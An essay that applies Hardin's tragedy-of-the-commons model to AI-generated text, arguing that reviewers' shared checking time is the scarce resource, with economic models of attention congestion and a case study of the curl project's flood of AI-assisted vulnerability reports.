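# Can AI-generated text pollute the knowledge commons? Hardin's overuse model and the scarcity of attention

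## Hardin's commons and the four ways a shared resource can fail

The tragedy of the commons is a model, used in economics and ecology, of how people ruin a shared resource. Each user gains from taking a little more while everyone shares the damage, so users keep taking until little remains. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in 1968. Researchers have since applied the model to fisheries, forests, groundwater and the Internet.

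Some now apply it to knowledge as well. A knowledge commons is shared information that a community makes, keeps and uses together, along with the rules for doing so. Examples include Wikipedia, open-source software and public archives of research papers. With a language model, anyone can send these places fluent text at almost no cost. Low-quality AI output in bulk is commonly called "slop". Unlike grazed grass, a fact is still there after someone has used it, so applying Hardin's argument to AI text requires identifying something else that runs out. The most likely candidate is the attention of the people who read and check.

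### The herdsman's sum

Hardin (1968) took the scenario in *The Tragedy of the Commons* from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Herdsmen share a pasture that anyone may use. For a long time, war, poaching and disease keep the herds smaller than the land can carry. Once those checks weaken, each herdsman considers what he would gain by adding one more animal. He keeps all the proceeds when he sells it, a gain that Hardin put at nearly +1. The animal also adds to overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his share is only a fraction of −1. Since his gain exceeds his loss, he keeps adding animals, and so do the others.

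Hardin's figures don't establish a tragedy, because if a cow brings in 1 and does 1 worth of damage in total, the group breaks even. The total damage has to exceed the gain. In an example with invented numbers, 10 herders share a pasture, and an extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but destroys grass worth 2 to the group. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead. The other nine lose 1.8 between them, so the group is down 1. Economists call that 1.8 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who causes it.

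If all ten herders add a cow, each gains 1 from his own and loses 0.2 for each of the ten cows added, which leaves him 1 worse off than if nobody had added any. But a herder who holds back alone is worse off still, because he loses 1.8 from the other nine cows and gains nothing.

More generally, suppose an extra cow brings its owner a gain of *b* and does total damage *c*, shared equally among *N* herders. The owner adds the cow whenever *b* is greater than *c/N*, and the group loses whenever *c* is greater than *b*. The tragedy occurs when both are true, which means *b* < *c* < *Nb*. With a single owner, no value of *c* meets this condition, which is why private property can solve the problem. With a thousand users, people can keep doing things that cause hundreds of times more damage than they gain. Since *b* is what remains after the owner's costs, anything that makes cows cheaper to raise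 increases *b* and leads owners to add more of them.

The result requires three conditions. The resource has to be rival, so one person's use leaves less for others. Access has to be open, so anyone may use the resource without limit or permission. And each user has to decide alone, for private gain. Herders who agreed on a limit could stop at the right number of cows, and so could a village that set a quota.

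### Putting something in

The essay's second version of the model, pollution, is closer to the problem of bad text. In pollution, Hardin wrote, the harm comes from "putting something in". His examples are sewage and chemical, radioactive and heat wastes in water, fumes in the air, and "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs" in the line of sight. The arithmetic is almost the same. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that cleaning a factory's waste would cost the owner 1, and that dumping it does 2 worth of damage, shared equally by ten people along the river, including the owner. By dumping, the owner saves 1 and bears 0.2 of damage, for a gain of 0.8, while the group as a whole loses 1.

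Waste dumped in a river does more harm when more people live along it. Hardin recalled his grandfather's saying that flowing water purifies itself every ten miles, which was roughly true when there were few people nearby. He concluded that whether an act is wrong depends on the state of the system at the time, since waste that harms nobody when a lone frontiersman dumps it is unbearable in a city.

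The remedies for overuse and pollution also differ. An owner can fence a pasture, but air and flowing water are hard to fence, so Hardin looked to laws and taxes that make dumping waste more expensive than treating it. He had no faith in appeals to conscience, since people who ignore them do better than those who follow them. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected.

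Near the end of the essay, Hardin returned to unwanted messages. He complained that shoppers have to put up with "mindless music" they never agreed to, and that advertisers "muddy the airwaves of radio and television" and spoil the view for travelers. The idea that messages can pollute a commons is therefore Hardin's own, but he treated it as one of the "matters of pleasure", did not explain what a billboard uses up, and did not mention false or careless statements. Anyone who wants to treat bad text as pollution has to supply the missing parts of the argument.

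### Four kinds of good

Whether a resource can be ruined by overuse, like Hardin's pasture, depends partly on what kind of good it is. For some time, economists sorted goods into private and public. In the 1970s, Vincent and Elinor Ostrom replaced that division with two questions, as Hess and Ostrom (2003) explain in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*. They asked whether one person's use subtracts from what others can have, and how costly it is to keep people out. A good is excludable if someone can, at reasonable cost, keep others from using it.

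| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a library's copy of a book; the hour of a reader who can ignore the mail | Club good: a password-protected server with capacity to spare |
| **Hard to exclude people** | Common-pool resource: grass on an open pasture; a public server near its limit; the hour of a reader who has promised to look at everything | Public good: a theorem |

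A library book is harder to classify than grass or a theorem. In *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007), the librarian Charlotte Hess and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom class the ideas in a book as a public good and the book itself as a private good. Two people cannot take home the same copy, and the library can refuse to lend it to either of them. Their table, however, lists libraries as a whole among the common-pool resources, next to irrigation systems.

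Whether a server is rival depends on its traffic. When traffic is light, one more visitor does not affect the others, but when the server is close to its limit, every request slows the rest. A reader's hour is always rival, since nobody can spend the same hour on two manuscripts. Whether it is excludable depends on the reader's duties. An editor who has agreed to open every submission cannot keep any submitter from using some of that time, which makes it much like Hardin's pasture.

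These shifts are a known problem with the table. Hess and Ostrom say both attributes vary across a range, and *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) disputes the usual view that they are fixed features of the good itself. A new technology or a new rule can move a good from one box to another.

### Why knowledge counts as a commons

By this table knowledge is a public good, so Hardin's argument should not apply to it. Peter Levine, in his chapter for the 2007 volume, cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that sharing an idea instructs the other person "without lessening mine". Hess and Ostrom accept this, and add that the common good grows as more people share useful knowledge. They still call knowledge a commons, because they define a commons as any resource, rival or not, that a group shares and that is vulnerable to social dilemmas such as free riding, where people take the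 benefit and leave the upkeep to others.

They divide knowledge into ideas, artifacts and facilities. Ideas are non-rival, so a theorem does not wear out with use. Artifacts are the articles, maps, databases and web pages that express ideas, and they are rival on paper but often non-rival in digital form. Facilities, such as libraries, archives and computer networks, store artifacts and make them available. They have physical limits, and an archive can run out of space or money.

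Hess and Ostrom also warn against carrying the phrase "open access" over from land to information. Open access to land can mean a free-for-all that strips the resource, but open access to information means that anyone may read it, which benefits the public: "the more quality information, the greater the public good". This claim covers only quality information. In 2003 they listed five property rights in a common-pool resource, including access, extraction and exclusion. Their list for digital knowledge has seven, and one of the additions is contribution, the right to add content. Who may read and who may add are therefore separate decisions, and knowledge being non-rival is a good reason only for letting everyone read.

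In 2007 their main worry was enclosure, the locking up of knowledge through patents, copyright and licensing. They gave pollution less attention, listing spam and a lack of quality control as examples in a table of good and bad outcomes without working out how either does damage. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, thinks they are right to draw the analogy but insists that knowledge commons are fundamentally different from traditional ones. The caution is fair. Spam may deserve to be called pollution, but it remains to be seen whether the herdsman's calculation applies to it.

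Later researchers have moved further from Hardin's example of a shared pasture. Madison's *Knowledge Commons* (2024) describes a framework that borrows from Ostrom and looks at social and technical systems mainly in terms of governance. *Constructing Commons in the Cultural Environment*, from The Wealth of the Commons, goes further and defines a commons as a regime for managing a resource, not as a place or a thing.

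### Members and rules

That definition would exclude Hardin's pasture, which had no management at all. Historians of actual commons have made the same complaint. According to *No Tragedy on the Commons* (Buck, 1985), only people who had inherited or received a right could use the English common. An essay from the Hampton Institute, which cites Buck under the name Cox, describes a rule called "stinting" that limited how many cows, pigs or sheep each commoner could graze. According to the essay, the only significant overstocking on record was by wealthy landowners who wanted to weaken poorer neighbors in disputes over enclosure. Buck attributes the decline of the commons partly to widespread abuse of the rules, along with land reform and the industrial revolution.

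Hess and Ostrom distinguish open access, where nobody has the right to exclude anyone, from common property, where a defined group can keep outsiders away. Hardin wrote as if every jointly owned pasture were open to all. This confusion did practical harm when many developing countries nationalized forests and waters that villagers had managed, then lacked the money and staff to keep users out, which turned working common property into open access. *The Tragedy of “The Tragedy of the Commons”*, an article in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, likewise traces the problem to nonexclusive access and calls Hardin's account "fundamentally incorrect".

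Hardin also assumed that herdsmen do not talk to one another. Ostrom (2009) reported in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, that letting participants communicate reduces overharvesting, contrary to what game theory predicts. Her field research found that most long-lived commons share certain features, including clear boundaries, monitoring by the members, and penalties that start small and grow. She found these features in small, homogeneous systems, and she and Hess left open whether they carry over to something as large as the knowledge commons. A website that takes contributions from strangers often lacks a clear boundary from the start.

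Hardin's historical error does limited damage to his argument. The *Editor's Introduction* (2016) to a journal issue on the commons points out that the English pasture was only a metaphor for him and his real subject was population. His logic also holds where its conditions are met. Hess and Ostrom cite the collapse of the California sardine fishery as a case that fits, and object only to the belief that every shared resource must end the same way.

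### Depletion, pollution, congestion and under-provision

Hardin's "ruin" covers several kinds of damage, and a cure for one may not help with another. A town library could suffer from all of them. Depletion is harm from taking too much out, as when readers steal books. Pollution is harm from putting something bad in, as when someone adds forged books to the shelves. Congestion occurs when too many users or messages compete for limited capacity, even if each is good, as when more people come to read on a Saturday than there are seats. Under-provision occurs when too few people contribute or do the upkeep, so that the catalogue falls out of date.

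Depletion is hardly a problem for digital text, because downloading a copy leaves the original in place. Pollution and congestion are hard to tell apart because both can start with someone adding something. If every contribution were true and competent, only the pollution would disappear. A library with a perfect detector of forgeries would still need more chairs or a limit on entry to deal with a Saturday crowd. Pollution and congestion often occur together, because a librarian who is busy removing forgeries has less time for the people waiting at the desk.

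A commons can suffer from under-provision, meaning too few contributions, without any interference from outsiders. Hess and Ostrom describe how the University of Kansas set up an online archive and urged its researchers to deposit their papers. A year after the faculty senate endorsed the policy, the archive held only about 650 records. Selfishness may not fully explain this, since many academics did not yet know what such archives could do. People who only read the papers did no harm, and according to Hess and Ostrom, their use improves the archive. The free riders are the researchers who do not contribute even though the university expects them to.

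Enforcement can run short in the same way. Rules benefit everyone in the group, including those who didn't help write them, so each user has a reason to leave the writing to others. Hess and Ostrom call this a second-level dilemma, and they call the work of monitoring and punishing violations a third-level one. Users may agree on the rules and still find that nobody wants to enforce them.

### Questions for each case

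Five questions help to tell which failure is at work in a given case, and whether Hardin's model explains it.

1. What is scarce? It may be grass, seats, bandwidth or money. It may also be checking capacity, the hours of competent human or machine work available to review and correct contributions. If nothing is scarce, there is no tragedy to explain.
2. Does one more contribution reduce it? A page that nobody has to open may cost almost nothing, while a report that someone must answer uses up part of a working day.
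3. Does a true contribution reduce it too? If so, there is congestion, and better filtering alone will not end it. If only false or careless contributions do harm, the problem is pollution.
4. Who pays? Hardin's sum requires that the contributor escape most of the cost. A fee, a deposit or a damaged reputation can put some of it back on the sender.
5. Is entry open? Where moderators can turn people away, the case is nearer to the English village than to Hardin's pasture, and much depends on how cheaply they can do it.

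## The argument that attention is the commons

Reading a fact does not use it up, but it does take the reader's time. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) traces the worry about scarce attention to a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, who wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information consumes its recipients' attention.

Hardin's model applies to attention only if many people draw on the same attention and it is hard to keep them out. Scarcity alone is not enough. Money is scarce too, but other people can't normally spend yours without permission. Noual (2023) argues in *A Knowledge Producer's View on the Knowledge Commons* that attention meets both conditions from the perspective of knowledge producers.

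### Noual's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Using a piece of knowledge leaves it intact for everyone else.
2. Taking knowledge in uses attention.
3. Attention that someone spends on one piece is not available at that moment for another.
4. Digital media let almost any producer reach any reader, and readers cannot easily keep producers out.
5. For producers, then, attention is rival and hard to exclude people from, so Hardin's conditions hold.

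For Noual, using knowledge means understanding it, not just obtaining a file. A person can prop a door open with a library book on category theory without consuming any of the knowledge in it. Understanding the book takes attention, which replenishes but can't be saved for later.

Producers compete for people's time, and Noual adds that pieces of knowledge compete with one another, since what people already believe affects what they can take in later. If the milk industry has convinced the public that science has proved milk healthy, researchers with a more qualified finding will struggle to get it across. Such a belief can last for years, even though people have new time to read each day.

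The weakest step is the claim that readers cannot keep producers out. Noual bases it on technology, since smartphones capture attention faster than printed newspapers and there are more of them. But this is a difference of degree, and people can turn notifications off.

Noual also follows Hardin in blaming population growth for the problem, because more people means more producers. But each additional person is also a potential reader, so it is not obvious that a larger population makes attention scarcer. AI makes this part of the argument stronger than it was in 2023, because a language model can add text without adding a human reader.

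### Linked statements and local filters

Noual argues that Hardin's conditions hold but denies that ruin has to follow. Real village commons survived because villagers restricted who could use them, and people can restrict access to attention too. One way is to limit communication technology. Noual prefers to use the technology to build places with clear boundaries, and proposes a system called the MMM, or Mutual Mutable Medium.

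In this system, people would publish single statements and questions rather than whole documents, and connect them with labeled links such as "answers", "nuances" or "differs from". Each person or community would keep its own collection and decide what enters it. A reader would start from something already in that collection and follow links outward, so a statement that nobody had linked to anything would be almost invisible.

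Duplicates waste attention because people read them and find nothing new. The MMM would merge identical statements and credit both authors. Noual considers what happens if Bob republishes Alice's idea and wants to hide the resemblance. Bob has to place his copy far from hers and link it well to its new surroundings, or nobody will find it. Making those links is some useful work, even if he doesn't intend it to be.

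Readers could also set filters, such as one that ignores any claim nobody has yet supported, questioned or qualified in depth. The filters would act on a statement's position among the links, not on its meaning, so readers would find it harder to shut out every opposing view. Noual would keep bad claims in the record with their corrections attached.

The example filter has a problem that Noual does not discuss. If everyone ignores claims that nobody else has examined, nobody examines a new claim. Each reader would prefer that someone else read it first. Such filters protect individuals by relying on careful first readers, a shared resource that can run short. Noual also expects shallow and reliable contributions to attract different links, but only a working system with many users could test this hypothesis.

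### Cows and winter hay

Noual takes another remedy from Törbel, a village in southern Switzerland with a shared summer pasture. In *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common* (1976), the anthropologist Robert Netting reports that a rule of 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the pasture than they could feed during the winter. Winter feed came from each family's own hay meadows, so the size of these private meadows limited how much each family could use the common pasture. The village was still enforcing the rule when Netting wrote.

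Noual thinks knowledge has a similar limit. Writers have to spend some of their own attention making something worth reading before they ask for other people's, and competent writers hold work back until they have. Noual thinks the same should apply to people who pass on what others have written. In this view, nobody should send out more information than they can master themselves, and those who do are free riders because they give too little of their own attention for the attention they receive.

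The comparison leaves out how Törbel enforced its limit. Noual calls the limit a natural rule and expects farmers who break it to harm themselves. But without a penalty, a farmer could presumably have grazed extra cows all summer and sold them in the autumn. Netting reports that the village severely fined anyone who tried to take more than their share. Twenty-two residents had also agreed in 1483 that an outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to the pasture. *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity* (Netting, 1993) adds that the rules required yearly maintenance work. An online archive that adopted only the principle about hay would lack most of what made the system work.

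### A model of the crowded mailbox

In *Information Congestion* (2008), the economists Anderson and de Palma model mathematically how junk mail, spam and telemarketing crowd a consumer's attention, which they treat as common property that advertisers overuse.

Suppose that many firms could each send one message to the same person. Rank them from the firm with the most to gain to the firm with the least, and let θ be a firm's place in the ranking, from 0 to 1. A firm at place θ earns π(θ) if the person reads its message. Sending costs every firm γ. A share *n* of the firms send messages, and the person reads an amount φ, measured on the same scale. Because the person picks messages at random, each has a chance φ/*n* of being read. Firms keep joining until the last one only breaks even:

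(φ/*n*) · π(*n*) = γ

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of cheaper sending. Suppose π(θ) = 1 − θ, so the top firm earns 1 if the person reads its message and the bottom firm earns nothing. Suppose also that φ stays at 0.2, so the person reads a fifth of the messages that all the firms together could send. The equation then gives *n* = 0.2/(0.2 + γ).

| | Sending costs 0.10 | Sending costs 0.01 |
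|---|---|---|
| Share of firms that send (*n*) | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Chance that the person reads a given message | 30% | 21% |
| Average payoff to the sender of a message the person reads | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Last sender's expected payoff, before the cost of sending | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss to the other senders from one more message | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The bottom two rows are Hardin's calculation in another form. The person reads a fixed number of messages, so each time they read the newcomer's message, they leave someone else's unread. On average, the displaced message was worth more to its sender. When sending costs 0.10, the last firm to join expects a payoff of 0.10 and costs the others 0.20. When sending costs 0.01, the last firm expects only 0.01 and costs the others 0.11, eleven times its own payoff. The harm is congestion, which honest messages also cause.

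Cheaper sending also saves the firms money. In the example, their combined profit after costs rises from 0.067 to 0.095. But if the government adds a tax of 0.09 to the real sending cost of 0.01, the weakest firms drop out, and profits plus tax revenue come to 0.127. Open access therefore wastes 0.032 compared with the tax.

### When readers give up

How much people read depends on what they receive. In Anderson and de Palma's full model, the reader can't tell beforehand which messages are good, and so keeps opening them until the effort of one more outweighs the average benefit of a message. If the firms with the most to gain also tend to have the offers readers like best, every weaker firm that joins lowers the average, and the reader opens fewer messages.

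We can add this to the example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the reader's benefit from a message is also 1 − θ, and the effort of opening another grows in proportion to the number already opened, at a rate that makes φ equal 0.2 when sending costs 0.10. When the cost falls to 0.01, the reader lowers φ to 0.16, and the chance of being read falls to 17%, rather than the 21% it would be if φ had stayed at 0.2. Senders of good messages lose along with everyone else.

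A small tax on sending reverses this process in a congested mailbox. It removes the weakest messages, so the average improves and people read more of the rest. Readers gain, and so do senders as a group once the tax revenue is counted.

The problem is worse when the messages most profitable to senders are the ones readers value least. Anderson and de Palma compare this to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good. High-profit senders fill the mailbox until the others can't cover their costs. If the remaining messages are not worth opening, the reader stops opening any, even though some senders had messages the reader would have welcomed.

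*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) models another possible failure, a "collapse" in which producers make low-quality content and audiences stop being selective. Showing people more content does not necessarily help, because much depends on whether they can tell good work from bad. The paper therefore favors helping them do so before quality deteriorates.

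One assumption in Anderson and de Palma's model that matters for a knowledge commons is that each sender sends only one message. This is reasonable only if a second message would be unprofitable. In their worked example, where sending a message costs 0.01, a second would be profitable for the top firm because it would raise the firm's chance of being read at least once from 21% to about 38%. The example therefore understates how many messages would arrive if senders could send more than one.

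They also assume that no message harms its reader, since a reader can always ignore a bad offer. But a reader may believe a false claim in an encyclopedia and repeat it. Their readers choose messages at random, although the main results still hold when readers first sort the mail into "yes", "no" and "maybe" piles and run out of time for the "maybe" pile. Finally, each message in the model affects only its sender and its reader, but a bad paper that a reviewer accepts mostly harms people who rely on it later.

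### Making senders risk money

If cheap sending causes the crowding, one answer is to charge only the senders who waste others' time. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond". The recipient announces a price for first contact, and a stranger must deposit that amount or the system destroys the message. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to return the money or keep it.

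The proposal relies on senders knowing what they are sending. A filter can only infer this from the text, which senders can disguise almost without limit. Loder and colleagues cite an estimate that there are more than 600 quintillion ways to misspell or respace "Viagra". A flat tax requires no inference, but it charges an old friend as much as a swindler, whereas a bond costs the friend nothing if the recipient returns it.

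Loder and colleagues show that under some conditions a bond does more good than a filter that never makes a mistake. Suppose the recipient would lose 1 by reading a message and the sender would gain 5 (invented numbers). A perfect filter set up to protect the recipient would block the message. With a bond, the sender can pay the recipient 2, and both gain.

But recipients might abuse the system. Each has a monopoly on their own attention, and Loder and colleagues find that a greedy recipient sets the price too high and loses messages that would have benefited both sides. A public archive that requires deposits may also deter honest newcomers with little money more than it deters spammers. The newcomers can't be sure that a reviewer will like their work, while a spammer can treat lost deposits as a business expense.

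### Clean air is non-rival too

Using a non-rival resource doesn't deplete it, but the resource can still be polluted. Clean air, like knowledge, is non-rival, since on an ordinary day one person's breathing leaves as much for everyone else, yet factories can foul it. Bad text could therefore damage a body of knowledge even if readers had unlimited time.

Noual mentions air pollution as a comparison but does not pursue it, because a theory of polluted knowledge would need a standard of pure knowledge, and people would disagree about that. The philosopher Neil Levy offers a way around this problem in the book *Bad Beliefs*. Levy argues that people who hold bad beliefs are often responding rationally to the evidence they have. Since nobody can check most claims personally, people rely on cues about who is an expert and which sources are reliable. In the chapter *Epistemic Pollution*, Levy describes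 one form of pollution, in which people who want to deceive others imitate these cues. We can identify it by checking whether a source has the expertise or reliability that its cues suggest, without first agreeing on a list of pure facts.

*Boek Review Bad Beliefs* points out that imitation works because the cues are normally worth following. This suggests a version of Hardin's model in which the shared resource is the reliability of those cues rather than attention. If footnotes and technical language usually indicate that an author has done some research, someone who fakes them gains all the credibility, while the damage to the cues falls on everyone who writes or reads honest work. As the fakes multiply, the cues become less useful, even to the fakers.

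Levy focuses less on why people pollute, and the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes objects that the account neglects strategic actors who gain from polluting. The objection matters here because Hardin's model is about incentives. To predict more pollution, we need to know who profits and how much of the damage they escape.

Writers on AI have since taken up the term. Epistemic pollution is the most developed of the objections to slop in MINT Lab's survey *AI Slop*. Acquier and Cossey (2025), in *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution*, apply the term to low-quality, misleading or fabricated information, such as a pseudo-scientific article with the chatbot Grok 3 as co-author. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, applies it to any work that looks like a real contribution but can't be relied on, whether fraudulent or careless.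 This definition suits AI text better than one limited to deliberate deception, because someone can submit a plausible paper without knowing that it is worthless.

How much harm this does is harder to establish. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an economy in which every consumer suffers a penalty that grows with the total amount of AI content. Cheaper AI content makes society worse off, even though prices fall, if consumers are sensitive enough to the noise, and better off if they are less sensitive. Zhang and Zhang assume this penalty rather than measure it, so their model doesn't establish which outcome to expect.

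### Private attention and pooled checking

Critics of the attention argument can say that there is no shared pool to overuse. Each person owns their attention, which renews every day, and can guard it with filters or by switching off their phone. A reader with a full mailbox can start again the next morning, while a collapsed fishery can take decades to recover. On this view, crowded mailboxes are a separate, private problem for each person, however many people have them.

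Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025) support the commons view and want a tax on capturing attention, but in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* they concede that an individual's attention is in theory excludable. They argue, however, that it is hard to ignore someone shouting nearby or a notification designed to be noticed. They also argue that the combined attention of a platform's users is open to everyone who posts there, unless the platform bans some people or shows their posts to fewer readers. That exception is large, because social networks routinely rank posts.

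*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) describes a computer simulation in which the commons is trust, and attention is a private budget. Attention to credible material repairs trust, and attention to misinformation damages it. When trust is low, credible material takes more effort to process, so people turn further toward misinformation. In one test, a temporary surge of misinformation pushed the simulated population into a state of low trust and low credibility. If real people behave this way, misinformation can do lasting harm in addition to wasting their attention at the time. But Malhotra built this feedback between trust and attention into the model, so the simulation is not evidence that it exists.

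Filters also protect readers less well than the objection suggests. Anderson and de Palma point out that spam filters make people lose important messages along with the junk. They also find that too many people, from society's point of view, join lists that let them refuse all sales calls, because they don't consider what the callers lose. A reader who blocks all strangers avoids unwanted messages but makes it harder for anyone new to be heard.

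The better reply to the critics is that contributors all draw on the same limited checking time. Journals, archives and software projects depend on people who have agreed to examine whatever comes in. Ma observes that a scientific community can keep up only while the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what its members can do together. Suppose that 100 reviewers give 5 hours a week each and a paper takes 10 hours to check (invented numbers). They can check 50 papers a week. If 60 arrive, either 10 go unchecked or each gets less time than it needs, so the extra submissions take reviewing time from other authors without their agreement.

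Reviewers' hours are a common-pool resource until the reviewers quit. Private and shared resources can exist side by side. In Törbel, for example, families owned their hay meadows individually and the summer pasture together. The time a person spends reading in the evening is more like a meadow, while a review queue is more like the pasture, so the argument that attention is a commons is much stronger for shared checking than for attention in general.

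AI could add to this capacity as well as use it up. Ma doubts that better models will solve the problem on their own, because someone can use a model to produce many plausible papers with little effort, whereas a checker has to work through each one. The outcome depends on how much effort checking takes compared with writing. If automated checking becomes reliable and easy enough, a community can handle more submissions without finding more reviewers. Mathematics has an advantage because software such as Lean can check a formal proof step by step. Ma proposes that scientists publish a "blueprint" with each paper, an idea borrowed from a tool for planning such proofs. The blueprint would map the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions, much like Noual's linked statements, so that reviewers could inspect one part of the argument at a time.

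### When writing no longer takes effort

For a long time, writing a plausible paper took expertise and labor. Ma argues that this requirement acted as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened it without making checking similarly easy. IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a report from Columbia University, likewise describes how content that costs almost nothing to produce overwhelms both human attention and institutions' filters.

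Faster writing undermines the rule about winter hay. In a hypothetical example, a technical report takes eight hours to write and one hour to check, so one full-time checker can keep up with eight full-time writers. If AI cuts the writing time to six minutes, one person can produce 80 reports in an eight-hour day, enough to occupy the checker for ten days. The archive's rules are the same, but the time it takes to write no longer keeps submissions within what the checker can handle.

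Noual's rule that people should master what they send out still makes sense as a principle. Someone who submits AI text without reading it is doing what Noual criticized in people who pass on messages thoughtlessly. But a finished text no longer shows whether its sender spent any attention on it. Noual's links and Ma's blueprints may have the same weakness, since a model that can write a convincing paper can probably produce a convincing map of its argument.

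Communities that relied on the effort of writing to limit contributions would then have to set explicit limits, as Törbel did with its fines and closed membership. A deposit or a quota works even when the text took no effort to write, but it also turns away some people whose contributions would have been worth reading.

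## curl: when false reports gave way to true ones and the queue still overflowed

curl is a free program and software library for moving data across the Internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and online services. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads its development, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. People who think they have found a security flaw in curl report it to a small team. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it. Those hours are pooled checking time of the kind that makes attention most like a pasture, and Stenberg has published detailed figures on how AI has affected them.

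### What it takes to check one report

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handles reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit and are therefore more urgent than ordinary bugs. Reports arrive privately through HackerOne, a website that collects them for software projects. The team, then seven experienced maintainers, examines each claim and, if it seems to have merit, runs test code and questions the reporter. This stage takes from hours to several days, and most reports go no further. If the vulnerability is real, the team agrees on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a fix and works out which past change introduced the mistake. It then publishes an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalog.

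In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that a report occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. Judging a report therefore takes 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, even if the sender produced it in a minute. The team can't skip reports, because an unread one might describe a security flaw in billions of devices.

### The bounty and the invented reports

From 2019, people could earn a reward, known as a bug bounty, for reporting genuine vulnerabilities in curl. Rewards ranged from $500 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg at the FOSDEM conference. By July 2025 the program had uncovered 81 genuine vulnerabilities and paid out more than $90,000.

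The bounty worked as long as finding something to report took skill and time. Once chatbots arrived, anyone could ask one to find a vulnerability and make it sound horrible, then send the answer to the team. In the first half of 2025, about 20% of submissions were AI slop and only about 5% reported genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimated that one in six had been genuine in earlier years.

One report from May 2025 described an attack using HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugging tool. But the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

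Hardin's calculation fits this period well. A sender risked a few minutes for a chance at thousands of dollars, while the team did nearly all the work of checking. Nobody had to act in bad faith, and Stenberg thought many of the senders sincerely believed they were helping.

He tried several remedies before giving up on the bounty. He used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowers the reputation of people who send invalid reports, but a newcomer has little reputation to lose. Public shaming helped somewhat. Unlike the villagers of Törbel, the senders were strangers who could change their names.

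Stenberg also considered charging a fee that the project would refund for a proper report, much like the attention bond. He thought the fee would probably slow senders down, but it seemed hostile to him for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect it. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

### The false reports disappear

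At first it was hard to tell whether ending the bounty had worked. On February 4, Stenberg said it might not make much difference. Three weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he wrote that the flow of reports had fallen substantially. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code, so some senders may not have found the new address. GitHub's reporting system suited the team badly, and on March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

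The reports returned in greater numbers than before, without the invented ones. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported about twice as many submissions as in 2025, with 15 to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the 2024 rate. By October, according to *ignore the slop* (2026), every one of the hundreds of vulnerability reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and slop was "practically gone".

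Ending the bounty can't explain all of this, because removing the money should have reduced the number of reports, and the number rose. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* quotes Stenberg as saying that the main cause was better tools, since HackerOne had done almost nothing new and countless other projects had seen the same change. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, three other widely used projects, supported his account. The lack of a reward may still have kept some opportunists away from curl.

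Even at a rate of 16%, most reports were not "true" in the sense of describing a vulnerability. But according to Stenberg's later figures, about 43% of the reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug, so counting both kinds, more than half described a real problem with the software.

By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In his weekly email, *Daniel's week* of May 18, 2026, Stenberg noted that 18 had arrived in 24 hours one Thursday that month, as many as in two months two years earlier. He was spending almost all his days on the reports, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

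### A queue with 40 hours

An example with invented numbers shows why better reports did not bring relief. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for checking and receives 7 reports a week, each taking 8 hours to check. The team finishes 5, so the backlog grows by 2 every week. After ten weeks the backlog is 20 reports, which would take four weeks to clear even if no new ones arrived. Curl did receive seven reports in one April week, according to *Daniel's week* of April 11, 2026.

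| What arrives each week | Hours needed | Change in the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 7 false reports at 8 hours each | 56 | 2 more waiting |
| 7 true reports at 8 hours each | 56 | 2 more waiting |
| 5 false reports at 3 hours each, 2 true reports at 8 hours each | 31 | None |
| 7 true reports at 5 hours each | 35 | None |

The first two rows are the same because the queue depends only on how many reports arrive and how long each one takes. A perfect detector of false reports would empty the queue in the first row, which is pollution, but would have no effect on the second, which is congestion. curl's problem was pollution in 2025 and has mostly been congestion since March 2026.

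The third row shows that a rise in quality can even cause a backlog. A team that can dismiss false reports quickly may keep up with a mix of good and bad reports, then fall behind when all of them are good. Stenberg noted in the slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that higher-quality reports take more time.

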